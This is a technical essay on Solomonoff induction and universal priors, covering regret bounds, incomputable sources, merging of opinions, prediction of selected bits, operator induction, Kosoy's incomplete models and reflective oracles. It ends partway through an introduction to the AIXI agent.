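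The argument also applies to every universal prior, including those whose weights don't depend on simplicity. Suppose we list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The hypothesis at position one million has a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), which by itself gives a limit of about 350,000. If the weight at position i were 2^(−K(i)) instead, the limit would be about 14, since a program can specify one million in about 40 bits.

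The first mixture, like every universal mixture, already includes the second as one of its hypotheses. The hypothesis at position one million therefore has a limit of about 14 in the first mixture too, plus a constant that depends on the second mixture's position on the list. This makes the comparison weaker evidence for preferring short descriptions than it appears.

A universal prior needs no added preference for short descriptions, because dominating the whole class already produces one. This favours Sterkenburg's view that simplicity is not a separate ingredient. The argument doesn't extend to the plain mixture, which is not a member of the class it mixes over. In that mixture, quickly falling weights can leave a hypothesis with a permanently tiny share of the prior, so a slower decline can make a real difference to the bounds.

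The bound shows only that M learns a source quickly if the source has a short description on the chosen machine. The theorem gives no reason to think that real sources have such descriptions. Advocates could still say that a preference for simplicity that nobody can avoid is the best kind of justification, but they would also need such a reason to recommend Occam's razor as a guide to the world.

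## What happens when the true distribution is not among the hypotheses?

The convergence theorem does not apply to a source whose probabilities no program can compute. The regret bound still applies, because it compares M with other predictors and makes no assumption about the source. This comparison is enough to prove that M predicts well on average for some incomputable sources, including every coin with an incomputable bias, but it proves very little for others.

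### A guarantee for every sequence

Let ν be any computable measure, used as a predictor. M dominates ν with a constant of about 2^(−K(ν)). Taking logarithms, as before, shows that M's total log loss exceeds ν's by at most K(ν) + c bits on every sequence, where c depends only on the universal machine. If ν has a 500-bit description and c is small, M's average loss over a million bits is at most about 0.0005 bits per step higher than ν's.

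The bound holds for every string, so it also holds for expected losses on random data from any source. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, admits that this takes some getting used to. The constant depends only on a predictor's initial weight, not on the source or on later changes in the weights.

Sterkenburg connects the bound to prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning in which a forecaster combines the predictions of a pool of experts, sees the outcome, and tries to do nearly as well as the best expert on any sequence. M does this with computable measures as the experts. Sterkenburg notes that the combined predictions need not converge to the correct bits, even when some expert's do. The bound limits a total, so the combined predictor can do badly at some steps if it makes up for them at others.

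The prior doesn't have to contain the source μ, as long as it contains one good predictor of it. Suppose that no program computes μ, but some computable ν predicts it well, meaning that ν's expected log loss exceeds μ's by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of bits. M's expected loss is at most a constant higher than ν's, so M also predicts μ well in this sense.

### A coin with an incomputable bias

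Take the coin whose bias encodes which programs halt. No program can compute its probabilities, but a very simple program can predict it. Laplace's rule says that after n flips, k of them ones, the probability of another 1 is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace applied this rule to the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 mornings since the creation, all with a sunrise, which makes the probability that the sun fails to rise tomorrow 1 in 1,826,215. Ryabko points out that the rule's model is obviously wrong here, since sunrises on different days are not independent. The model is right for coin tosses, and the rule needs no information about the coin's bias.

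Multiplying the rule's successive predictions gives any string with k ones and n − k zeros the probability

k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!.

For 110, the predictions are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, and their product is 1/12, which equals 2! × 1!/4!.

A coin, whatever its bias, gives the same probability to every string of length n with k ones. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such strings, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so each has a probability of at most k!(n − k)!/n!. This bound is n + 1 times the probability that Laplace's rule gives the string, so the rule's regret relative to the coin is at most log₂(n + 1) bits.

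M's regret relative to Laplace's rule is at most a constant, so its regret relative to the coin is at most log₂(n + 1) plus that constant. If the constant is 100 bits, M's regret after a million flips is at most about 120 bits. As in the proof of the convergence theorem, multiplying the expected regret by (ln 2)/2 bounds the expected total squared error, here at about 42. The expected squared error per flip therefore averages at most about 0.00004, which is equivalent to an error of about 0.0065 on every flip.

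Another route to a similar result explains why incomputability does so little harm. Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, considers a mixture of all coins whose biases are fractions. When the true bias is not a fraction, some fraction is still as close to it as we like. For instance, a fraction with ten binary digits can come within 1/2048 of any bias. If the true bias is near 0.7, using this fraction instead adds less than one bit to the expected loss over a million flips. A more precise fraction starts with a lower weight but adds less loss per flip, so it is worth using on a longer sequence. For any level of precision, the one-off loss due to the fraction's low starting weight becomes negligible per flip in the long run, so the mixture's average extra loss per flip tends to zero for every coin.

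### Which kind of convergence follows?

For the coin, M's average expected squared error over the first n steps is at most about

0.35 × (log₂(n + 1) + 100)/n,

which approaches zero. But the limit on the total keeps rising, by about 0.35 each time the sequence doubles in length. Each doubling therefore allows up to 35 more expected steps with an error above 0.1. For a computable source the total is finite, so these errors must eventually stop. Here the bound only forces them to become rarer.

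A predictor can have a small regret of this kind and still make large errors forever. Suppose the data are all 1s, and a predictor gives each 1 a probability of 1, except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it gives 1/2. In the first million steps it makes 20 such errors and loses 20 bits, about as much as the bound for Laplace's rule allows. Its average error approaches zero, but its individual predictions never converge. Leike gives a general version in which the bad steps can be arbitrarily rare.

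The strongest of several notions of success in work on "merging of opinions" concerns the entire future. A predictor ξ merges strongly with a source μ if, with probability one, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event approaches zero. These events include "the next bit is 1" and "every later bit is 1". Blackwell and Dubins proved that ξ merges strongly with μ if every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ, a condition called absolute continuity. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the converse in 1994 for any ξ that gives positive probability to every finite string that μ can produce.

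Laplace's rule fails this test even on a coin that always lands 1. After n ones, it gives probability (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) to the next k bits being ones. After a million ones, the probability of another million is only about one half, and the probability of ones forever is zero. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* raises this as an objection to the rule, because under it no number of black ravens would support the claim that all ravens are black. M avoids the problem in this case because a program that prints ones forever has positive weight.

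But M does not merge strongly with a coin whose bias θ is incomputable. To see why, suppose that it did.

1. After some finite string s, M's probability for every future event would be within 0.1 of the coin's.
2. The coin gives a probability of at least 15/16 to the proportion of ones in the next n flips being within 2/√n of θ. M would therefore give this event a probability above 0.8.
3. A program that contains s could improve its lower estimates of M until some range of proportions of width 4/√n had more than half of M's probability after s. (It also needs a fixed number slightly above half of M(s), to know when to stop.)
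4. The range centred on θ has more than half of the probability too, so the two ranges overlap. The centre of the range the program found is therefore within 4/√n of θ.
5. By choosing a large n, the program could compute θ to any accuracy, which contradicts the assumption that θ is incomputable.

Weaker notions of merging concern only the near future. In weak merging, ξ's probabilities for the next bit, or for any fixed number of coming bits, converge to μ's with probability one. Kalai and Lehrer showed that ξ merges weakly with μ if each new bit multiplies the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x), where x is the string so far, by a factor that approaches 1 with probability one. Laplace's rule meets this condition for every coin, because the proportion of ones approaches the coin's bias.

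Almost weak merging allows errors to continue forever, as long as the average error approaches zero with probability one. Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky proved in 1996 that ξ achieves this if it dominates μ up to a factor that shrinks more slowly than exponentially. Normalised M meets this condition because it gives each string of length n at least a fixed multiple of 1/(n + 1) times the coin's probability.

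| Kind of merging | What approaches zero | Laplace's rule, any coin | M, incomputable bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Largest difference for any future event | No | No |
| Weak | Difference for the next bit | Yes | Does not follow from the regret bound |
| Almost weak | Average difference over the steps so far | Yes | Yes, if normalised |

The last row may be enough for someone who has to predict one bit at a time, but it is not enough for someone who needs a good prediction at one particular step or a probability for something in the distant future.

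### Which families can a mixture predict?

The coins form an uncountable family, but a mixture of countably many of them predicts them all on average. Ryabko's 2009 paper shows that this holds more generally. If a predictor of any form succeeds on every member of a family of sources, then some mixture of countably many members does too.

Ryabko proves this both for strong merging and for a notion of success that requires only that the expected log loss per bit approach the source's own. The 2020 book adds a result for finite sequences. For any family and any rival predictor, there is a countable mixture of the family's members whose expected loss after n steps exceeds the rival's by at most 8 log n plus smaller terms, whichever member is the source. This holds even if the rival does not predict the family well.

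The weights matter for the average notion of success, though not for strong merging. In one of Ryabko's examples, hypothesis k prints k zeros and then ones forever, for k = 1, 2, 3, …. The true source prints only zeros, so every hypothesis is wrong. After n zeros, only hypotheses with k at least n still fit. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their initial weights total 2^(−(n−1)), so the mixture has lost n − 1 bits. If the weights are proportional to 1/k², it has lost only about log₂ n bits. After a thousand zeros, the losses are 999 bits and about 11 bits. The slowly falling weights leave enough probability on late changes for the mixture to keep predicting zeros with increasing probability.

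These theorems do not guarantee that the mixture is computable, so M does not necessarily predict every family that some mixture can. But M does predict a family whenever a computable mixture can, and this covers far more than coins. A process is stationary if the probability of any pattern is the same wherever we start looking. Ryabko describes a mixture that includes, for every k, the processes in which each bit depends only on the last k bits and the probabilities are fractions. This mixture predicts every stationary process on average. With computable weights, it is a computable measure, so M's regret relative to it is bounded. M therefore also predicts every stationary process on average, whether or not the process is computable.

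Stationary processes can be arbitrarily complicated, however, and no single rate of convergence holds for all of them. We therefore cannot calculate in advance how small the average error must be after a million observations of an unknown stationary source, as we could for a million coin flips.

Ryabko calls the problem behind these examples the "middle case", between assuming that the source belongs to a class and assuming nothing about it. We assume only that some predictor in the class has an error that approaches zero on average, and ask for a single predictor that succeeds whenever this holds. Any countable class has a solution, since a mixture with positive weights has bounded regret relative to each member. The class of all stationary predictors has no solution. I think the middle case describes the appeal of M better than the realizable case does, because it assumes only that some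 program predicts the source well, which is a much weaker claim than that some program computes the source's true probabilities.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bounded regret is less helpful if no hypothesis is close to the source. Suppose a fair coin produces the data, and the only hypotheses are a coin that gives a one with probability 1/4 and a coin that gives a one with probability 3/4. If the two start with equal weights and the data contain d more ones than zeros, the odds in favour of the second coin are 3^d to 1. An excess of only ten ones makes the odds 59,049 to 1.

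With a fair coin, the lead almost surely switches between the two hypotheses infinitely often, but its typical size grows like the square root of the number of flips. The mixture is therefore nearly certain of one false hypothesis most of the time, but it never settles on either. It loses about 1.21 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for the fair coin. Its total loss is at most one bit more than that of either hypothesis, as the regret bound guarantees.

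Hutter calls a class of coins dense if it has a coin between any two biases, and "gappy" otherwise. He considers sequences on which the mixture's total log loss never falls more than a fixed number of bits below that of one of its coins. The mixture's predictions converge to that coin's on every such sequence if and only if the class is dense. M includes every coin with a computable bias, so an unknown coin's bias cannot lie in a gap.

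Wrong hypotheses can also be harmless. As Leike points out, if a coin gives ones one time in three and the only hypothesis is one time in four, someone who always bets on the more probable bit makes the same bets as someone who knows the truth. But low log loss does not ensure good bets. Suppose the source gives ones 90% of the time, and there are two hypotheses:

| Probability of a 1 | Expected loss per bit | Bet | Wrong bets |
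| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.999999 | 1.99 bits | 1 | 10% |
| 0.49 | 1.02 bits | 0 | 90% |

Bayes' rule moves nearly all the weight to the hypothesis with the lower loss. Someone using the mixture would then bet on 0 and be wrong 90% of the time. Using the other hypothesis, they would have been wrong only 10% of the time, but its overconfidence gave it a higher loss.

A larger class can reduce this problem. If a program guesses correctly nine times in ten, another program can assign each of its guesses a probability of 90%. This second program loses about 0.47 bits per step on average, and M's total loss is at most a constant higher. M loses at least one bit each time it guesses wrong, so it can be wrong on at most about 47% of steps in the long run. This guarantee holds even for an arbitrary sequence, but it is much weaker than the original program's 10% error rate.

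Peter Grünwald and John Langford proved that in classification, where the task is to assign labels to examples, a Bayesian predictor's error rate can stay above that of a good classifier no matter how many examples it is trained on. In their construction, the prior gives the good classifier positive weight, but every hypothesis misdescribes the noise in the labels.

Regret in log loss can also grow large if the class is uncountable. Ryabko constructs a class for which every Bayesian mixture has regret that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, although another predictor's regret does not. The data use the symbols 0, 1 and 2. For each sequence of zeros and ones in which the proportion of ones settles at, say, 11%, the class contains one predictor that gives 1 a probability of 11% and 0 a probability of 89% as long as the data match that sequence. After the first mismatch, it always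 predicts 2.

Each of these predictors loses about half a bit per symbol on its own sequence, and a mixture also has to divide its prior among all of them. There are about 2^(n/2) typical strings of length n, so the predictors that still fit a typical string after n symbols started with only about 2^(−n/2) of the weight. This adds another half bit per symbol to the mixture's loss. After a thousand symbols, the mixture has lost about 1,000 bits, while a coin with 11% ones, which is not in the class, has lost about 500.

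Ryabko concludes that it is better to choose a class large enough to include the source, even if no predictor can do very well on the whole class, because a combination of wrong models may be useless. The construction only works with uncountably many rivals, so it does not contradict M's bound, in which each rival has its own positive weight. The example of the two biased coins shows that Ryabko's advice applies to some extent to countable classes too. No prior includes every source, so M cannot fully satisfy it.

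### Low regret on a hopeless sequence

The extreme case is the bad sequence built against M, on which M loses at least n bits in n steps. By the regret bound, every computable predictor ν must then lose at least

n − K(ν) − c

bits. A fair coin loses exactly n. So no program can beat coin tossing on this sequence by more than a fixed number of bits, even though the sequence is completely determined.

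M also loses about n bits on n real coin flips, but that loss is unavoidable because even someone who knew the true distribution could not predict the flips. On the hopeless sequence, almost all of the loss comes from order in the sequence that no program can use. The regret bound is the same in both cases because it limits only how much more M loses than the best available predictor. If no available predictor does better than chance, M can match the best of them and still do no better than chance.

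## Can it learn one regularity without a model of everything else?

The regret bound limits only the total regret, so it guarantees little about any particular group of bits. This matters when only part of a sequence follows a rule, as when every second bit repeats the one before it (00 11 00 00 11 00…) and the other bits are arbitrary. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* remarks that any child would soon predict the repeated bits. The selected bits are those that a computable rule determines, and we can call the others free bits.

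In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) give the more practical example of training a classifier to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The sequence consists of film files, each followed by its label. The labelling rule should be fairly simple, but any realistic distribution over films would be very complicated, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov add that it isn't clear what "realistic" would mean. Predicting each label from the current film and the earlier examples is called online classification.

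### Why the usual bounds say little

The convergence theorem has the same weakness for films as for the tides in the harbour master's logbook. If the distribution of films takes ten million bits to describe, the limit on the expected total squared error is about 3.5 million, and all of that error could be in predicting the labels.

The regret bound doesn't show that M learns the copying rule either. In the sequence of repeated bits, a simple program can give each free bit a probability of one half and each copy a probability of one. After a million bits it has lost 500,000 bits, and M has lost at most a constant more. But the bound would still hold if M lost 0.9 bits on each free bit and 0.1 bits on each copy. M would then always give the correct copy a probability of only about 93%.

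To rule this out, we could compare M with a second predictor that matches M's predictions on the free bits and predicts every copy with certainty. Its advantage over M would equal M's total loss on the copies. If M dominated this predictor, that loss could not exceed a fixed bound. But no program can approximate M's conditional predictions from below, so the second predictor may not be among M's hypotheses.

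The same comparison shows that M's loss on the copies can grow without limit only if M beats every computable predictor on the free bits by a margin that also grows without limit. If the free bits are fair coin flips, this almost surely doesn't happen. But a guarantee for arbitrary free bits must also cover sequences whose free bits depend on M itself.

### Normalised predictions learn the pattern

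Marcus Hutter raised this question in 2004, and experts tried for six years without answering it. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* answers it for rules that read the bits so far and either predict the next bit or abstain. Suppose a program that always finishes computes such a rule, and the rule makes infinitely many predictions on a given sequence, all of them correct. Then the normalised probability that M gives to the correct bit approaches 1 at the positions where the rule predicts, whatever the other bits are.

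The proof uses the inputs that make the universal machine print x, the correct bits so far, followed by the wrong bit at a selected position.

1. Change the machine so that it stops as soon as its output contradicts the rule. It can check every bit, because the rule always gives an answer or abstains.
2. Each of these inputs now makes the machine print one finite string and stop. The total weight of all programs that print a string y and stop is about 2^(−K(y)), where K(y) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for y. M's probability for x followed by the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times 2^(−K(y)), with y as that string.
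3. Flipping the last bit of a string takes a fixed number of extra instructions. The same limit therefore holds, with a different constant, if y is x followed by the correct bit.
4. The normalised probability of the wrong bit is then at most a constant times 2^(−K(y))/M(y).
5. This ratio approaches zero along every infinite sequence.

For example, the probability M assigns to a string of n ones never falls below a fixed positive number. Programs that print n ones and stop must specify n, so their total weight is only about 2^(−K(n)).

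The proof of the general case of step 5 relies on a 2010 theorem that Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky communicated privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, but their own bounds imply the same convergence, so the result no longer depends on that theorem.

The rule only has to finish on every beginning of the actual sequence, not on every possible string. For example, a sequence might consist of programs, each followed by the first bit of its output. A predictor can run each program to find that bit. It would run forever on a program that prints nothing, but the sequence contains no such programs, and normalised M learns the pattern.

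Suppose instead that the nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it runs forever. A predictor can run the nth program and predict a 1 if it halts. This predictor is never wrong, but when the bit is 0 it runs forever instead of abstaining. The proof fails for rules of this kind because the machine in step 1 could wait forever for the rule's answer. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* leaves open whether M learns such rules, though its authors suspect it may not.

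### Why normalisation matters

Without normalisation, M can fail even on the repeated bits. The counterexample doubles every bit of the sequence on which M's predictions for 0 and 1 add up to almost zero at some steps. If a program prints the first n bits of the original sequence and then stops, we can change it to print each bit twice and stop just before the second copy of the last bit. The changed program is longer by a fixed amount. So wherever M loses almost all its probability on the original sequence, it loses at least a fixed fraction of its probability on the doubled sequence, just before the second copy of a bit.

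At such a step, M might give the correct copy a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001, with the other 0.399 lost. Dividing by their sum raises 0.6 to 0.998. The free bits can make M lose probability repeatedly, but they can't make it keep giving the wrong copy a substantial share of the probability that is left. Always predicting the more probable bit would therefore eventually get every copy right, with or without normalisation.

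This surprised the authors, who knew of no other result about M's predictions that depended on normalisation. The failure may also depend on the choice of universal prior. Bauwens and Kuznetsov allow any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others, whether or not it is a mixture. They think the unnormalised predictions fail for some of these priors but not all.

### How large can the errors be in total?

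Convergence alone doesn't determine how many errors to expect. When a program computes the whole sequence, M's errors add up to at most about 0.69 times the program's length in bits, plus a constant. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* suggested that a similar limit, proportional to the length of the program for the rule, might hold for selected bits.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some patterns, no fixed number limits the sum of M's errors at the selected bits. Two such patterns are every second bit being 0 and bits being repeated. The error at a selected bit is the normalised probability that M gives to the wrong value.

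The growth is extremely slow. For certain lengths N, there is a string of N bits on which the errors add up to at least a constant times

log N/(log log N)².

If we ignore the constant and use base-2 logarithms, this is 1 for a string of 65,536 bits and about 10 for a string of 2¹⁰²⁴ bits. The theorem uses a different finite string for each length. It rules out a single limit on the total error for all sequences with the pattern, but it doesn't produce one infinite sequence on which that error is infinite.

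The sum of squared errors, on the other hand, does have a fixed limit. Here k is the length of the program for the pattern or classifier:

| What follows the rule | What is added up | Upper limit, up to a constant factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any computable pattern | Squared errors | k⁴ × 4ᵏ |
| Any computable pattern | Errors in the first N bits | k² × 2ᵏ × (log N)² × (log log N)² |
| Labels from a classifier with a time limit | Squared errors | k³ × (log k)⁴ |

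For a 20-bit program, the expression in the first row is about 2 × 10¹⁷, and the one in the last row is about 3 million. Each extra bit multiplies the first expression by more than four, but adds only about 0.35 to the limit in the convergence theorem. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a polynomial limit, like the one for classifiers, holds for every pattern.

The limit for classifiers is still large. With a 500-bit labelling rule, k³ × (log k)⁴ is about 8 × 10¹¹, far more than the 3.5 million that the convergence theorem gave for films with a ten-million-bit description. But the limit for classifiers doesn't depend on how complicated the films are, and it holds even if no program can compute their distribution. The classifier must run within a computable time limit fixed in advance. This time limit can be enormous, but the constant factor in the limit for classifiers depends on it.

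### The game behind the bounds

The proofs use a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, take turns assigning probability to strings. Each starts with none, can only add probability, and can assign at most 1 in total. Alice tries to put probability on strings that break the pattern, and Bob tries to put enough probability nearby that hers is small by comparison. At each selected bit, we divide Alice's probability for the wrong value by Bob's total probability for both values. Alice wins if the squares of these ratios ever add up to more than an agreed limit along some sequence that follows the pattern.

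To apply the game to M, we have Alice play the rising estimates of M. If Bob has a computable winning strategy, his moves define a lower semicomputable semimeasure B. M dominates B with a constant of about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program for the pattern. M's errors are therefore at most about 2^K times the ratios in the game, and its squared errors are at most about 4^K times the squared ratios. The limit is exponential in K because the dominance constant multiplies the errors directly, whereas the proof of the convergence theorem takes the constant's logarithm.

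Bob's task would be easy if he could calculate Alice's final distribution in advance. He could divide his probability as she does at the free bits and put all of it on the correct value at the selected bits. The ratios would then add up to at most one. But he sees only her moves so far, and he can't take back probability he has put in the wrong place.

He solves this by tolerating a limited number of large ratios. For i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, he allows fewer than i(i + 1)2^i ratios above 2^(−i) along any sequence. When there are too many, he adds just enough probability along that sequence to bring one of them down to 2^(−i). Since this lowers all the other ratios too, he needs at most 1/(i(i + 1)) of his supply for each i. These amounts, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, add up to one.

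The sum of the squares has a limit because fewer than i(i + 1)2^i ratios lie between 2^(−i) and twice that value, so their squares contribute at most 4i(i + 1)/2^i. Over all i, these bounds add up to 32. Ratios above one need a small adjustment, which raises the limit. Without squaring, the contributions could be as large as 2i(i + 1), or 4, 12, 24 and so on, which have no finite sum.

Alice can exploit this with a strategy that Bauwens and Kuznetsov adapt from one by Mikhail Andreev and Akim Kumok. She plays the same smaller game at the ends of many different strings. Bob has to divide his probability among these games, so he has too little in at least one, and Alice can force a slightly higher total there. She then repeats the process, using this improved strategy as the smaller game. The total grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the length of the strings she needs.

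For classifiers, Bob can reduce the factor of about 2ᵏ in the errors to about (log k)² by playing against all the classifiers of a given length at once. His program then needs only a rough value of k, instead of the particular labelling rule. The time limit lets him list the classifiers, because he can replace any program that takes too long. Without it, he couldn't distinguish a slow classifier from a program that never answers.

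Bob's strategy resembles the halving algorithm, a standard method of online classification. Suppose that one of 1,024 classifiers is always right. If we always predict the label that most of the remaining classifiers give, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so we make at most ten mistakes. Bob similarly divides the possible sequences into k groups of branches, so that each sequence moves between groups only a few times. This works because all the classifiers make predictions at the same positions. The construction doesn't apply to general patterns, because they can also disagree about which bits are free.

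### Putting the prior on the labelling rule

If we already know which bits we want to predict, we can leave the others out of the prior. Solomonoff called this operator induction. The data are pairs of questions and answers, and each hypothesis gives a probability for every answer to a given question. For example, a question might be a description of a mushroom, and the answer either "edible" or "poisonous".

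After n pairs, a rule O that takes L bits to describe has the weight

2^(−L) × O(A₁|Q₁) × O(A₂|Q₂) × … × O(Aₙ|Qₙ),

where O(A|Q) is the probability that the rule gives to answer A when the question is Q. The prediction for the next answer is the average of the rules' predictions, using these weights. The probability of the questions never appears, so a rule gains nothing by predicting which mushrooms someone will find.

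Solomonoff proves that if a k-bit rule generates the answers, the expected total squared error over all the symbols in the answers is less than k ln 2. For a 500-bit rule, the limit is about 347, however complicated the questions are. The bound also holds for random answers, as long as the rule gives their probabilities.

He compares this with predicting each question and its answer together as a single object. That method also looks for regularities in the questions, which seems like more work than necessary. He thinks the regularities connecting questions to answers may be easier to find on their own, although this depends on the problem.

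If someone asks many questions about algebra and then switches to linguistics, small errors in algebra don't imply small errors in linguistics. A rule that answers both kinds of question needs a longer description, so k is larger and the theorem's limit on errors is higher.

Online algorithmic probability, which Alexey Chernov and colleagues defined in 2008, works in a similar way. It gives a probability to each series of questions and answers. Adding a question leaves this probability unchanged, and the probability is then split among the possible answers. Each answer may depend on the current question and on all the earlier questions and answers.

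Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that if a k-bit program computes the classifier, the total error of this method is at most k ln 2 plus a constant. The proof follows the one for a single computable sequence. The probabilities of the successive answers multiply to the probability of the whole series, because the questions in between do not reduce it. No normalisation is necessary. For a classifier that labels everything 0, the online method's total error has a fixed limit that holds for every series of questions, but M's does not, because M has to predict the questions as well.

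### Hypotheses that leave some probabilities open

A hypothesis can also avoid describing the whole source if it is a set of distributions instead of a single one, as in Kosoy's (2017) *Forecasting using incomplete models*. For example, the hypothesis "every second bit repeats the one before it" is the set of all distributions under which this is certain, so it assigns no probabilities to the other bits.

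Kosoy calls such a set an incomplete model. The set must be convex, meaning that if it contains two distributions, it also contains every mixture of them. It can express more than a fixed pattern. For instance, if the data use the symbols 0, 1 and 2, it can require each symbol to have a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This would fit any process we observe through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random symbol 30% of the time.

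Incomplete models are useful because a source may be much more complicated than the predictor and still have simple features. Kosoy points out that the realizable case requires the predictor to be more complex than the source, which is often unrealistic. Each incomplete model is a set of distributions, and the true distribution only has to belong to one of these sets.

Kosoy's main theorem shows that, for any countable collection of incomplete models, there is one forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to every model in the collection that contains the true distribution. Several models can be correct at once. For example, one might describe the repeated bits and another the frequency of ones. The free bits can even depend on the forecasts, as if an adversary chose them.

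The forecaster, which isn't a Bayesian mixture, sets prices in an imaginary market where gamblers bet on future observations. It must choose prices at which the gamblers together can't make a net profit, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. Each gambler can therefore make only a limited profit.

For the repeated bits, a gambler can always bet that the next copy will be correct. If a bet that pays one unit costs 0.9 or less, the gambler gains at least 0.1 each time. The price can't be that low infinitely often, because the gambler's profit would then be unlimited. The same is true of every price below 1, so the price approaches 1. For more general models, Kosoy constructs gamblers who profit on average whenever the forecasts stay away from a correct model.

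The forecasts cover more than the next bit. In the repeated-bits example, the forecast probability of a correct copy any fixed number of pairs ahead also approaches 1. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy doesn't consider how hard the prices are to compute.

Online learning also uses predictors that make forecasts only at certain times, called sleeping experts. Kosoy notes that the repeated bits example would fit this framework if we only wanted to predict the next observation. Incomplete models also allow hypotheses that narrow the possibilities without giving a full prediction, such as "the next symbol will be odd".

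Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed the approach into infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should act when each hypothesis is a set of distributions. Roughly, the agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case that a hypothesis allows.

### Making the imitating rival a hypothesis

A rival that copies M's predictions on the free bits would give a simple proof, but the hypothesis class doesn't include one. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a different class that does.

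A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that use the oracle. A program could use the oracle to predict its own output and then output the opposite, as in the diagonal arguments. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering randomly in borderline cases. The programs that use the oracle define a class of measures, and one member dominates all the others. Any program with access to the oracle can calculate this member's predictions to any accuracy.

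Kusum can therefore construct a rival that follows a rule wherever the rule applies and agrees with the predictor everywhere else. The rival belongs to the class, so the predictor dominates it, which puts a fixed limit on the rival's total advantage.

The rule can also specify a range of probabilities. Suppose that it says the next bit is 1 with a probability of at least 0.7, while the predictor says 0.5. The rival then says 0.7. If the rule is correct, the rival's expected log loss at this step is lower by at least 0.08 in natural units. Dominance limits the total of these gains to

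(k + C) ln 2,

where k is the length of the shortest program for the rule and C is a constant. With a 100-bit rule, and ignoring C, the expected number of steps at which the prediction is outside the permitted range by more than 0.2 is at most about 870.

The expected total squared distance from the permitted ranges is at most half of (k + C) ln 2. This is the same bound as in the convergence theorem, except that k now measures only the rule. The free bits can again be anything. A similar theorem covers statements about any fixed number of future bits, with a bound that grows with that number.

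The imitating rivals also guarantee calibration on every sequence, even when no rule is known to hold. This means that if the predictor infinitely often gives a 1 a probability in a small range around 0.7, the proportion of ones at those steps approaches that range. (Kusum gives less weight to predictions near the edge of the range.) Otherwise, a rival could gain an unlimited advantage by raising or lowering the predictions in that range.

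These results don't apply to M, because they need a class that contains the imitating rivals. No program can compute a reflective oracle, although some are limit-computable.

### What each method needs

| Method | Must know in advance which bits matter? | Rules covered | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalised M | No | Computable patterns without exceptions | Convergence; the limit on squared errors is exponential in k, or polynomial for classifiers with a time limit |
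| Operator induction | Yes | Computable answer probabilities | Total squared error below k ln 2 |
| Online algorithmic probability | Yes | Computable classifiers | Total error at most k ln 2 plus a constant |
| Kosoy's forecaster | No, but needs a countable list of models | Convex sets of distributions | Convergence, without a rate |
| Kusum's predictor | No, but needs a reflective oracle | Exact probabilities or ranges | Total squared distance at most about 0.35k plus a constant |

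For the films, we know in advance that only the labels matter, so operator induction or online algorithmic probability gives a much better guarantee than M with no obvious drawback. In the harbour master's case, people may not have noticed that the tides are the predictable part of the logbook, and then nobody can mark them as the answers. M doesn't need this information, because its theorem covers every computable pattern at once.

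M's guarantee is also less general because it doesn't cover random labelling errors, which matter in practice. If the person labelling the films makes random mistakes 5% of the time, no deterministic rule fits all the labels, so the theorems about M's selected bits no longer apply. Operator induction can use a rule that gives the right label a probability of 95%, and Kosoy's and Kusum's methods can also express such a rule. It is still an open question whether normalised M would learn the 95% rule from arbitrary films.

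## What changes for an agent that acts?

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a mistaken belief about an action can stop it from ever trying that action and discovering the mistake. A predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the outcome even when its prediction is wrong. Covering every computable hypothesis therefore guarantees less for an agent than for a predictor.

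### AIXI

Hutter extended Solomonoff induction to agents in 2000 with AIXI, a theoretical agent. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A history h is the list of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action after every history.

Each hypothesis is now an environment ν, which gives the probability of the percepts e₁…eₜ for every series of actions a₁…aₜ. Later actions can't affect earlier percepts. The prior is a mixture of all lower semicomputable environments:

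ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w_ν × ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ),

usually with the weights w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)). The hypotheses give no probability to the actions, just as the rules in operator induction give none to the questions.

The agent uses this mixture to choose actions. Let V(h) be the highest total reward it can expect after the history h. Then

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [γₜ × r + V(hae)],

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e.

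- ξ(e | h, a) is the mixture's probability of the percept e if the agent takes the action a after h.
- r is the reward in that percept, and γₜ is the discount, the weight that the agent gives to rewards at step t. The discounts add up to a finite total, so an infinite future has a finite value.
- V(hae) is the value of the history after one more action and percept. It assumes that the agent will also choose its later actions in the best way.

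We can calculate V by setting it to zero after some distant step, working backwards to the present, and repeating this with later and later steps. AIXI takes an action for which the sum is largest.

Suppose there are two levers and the discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives a reward of 1 under one hypothesis, which has weight 1/4, and always 0 under the other, which has weight 3/4.

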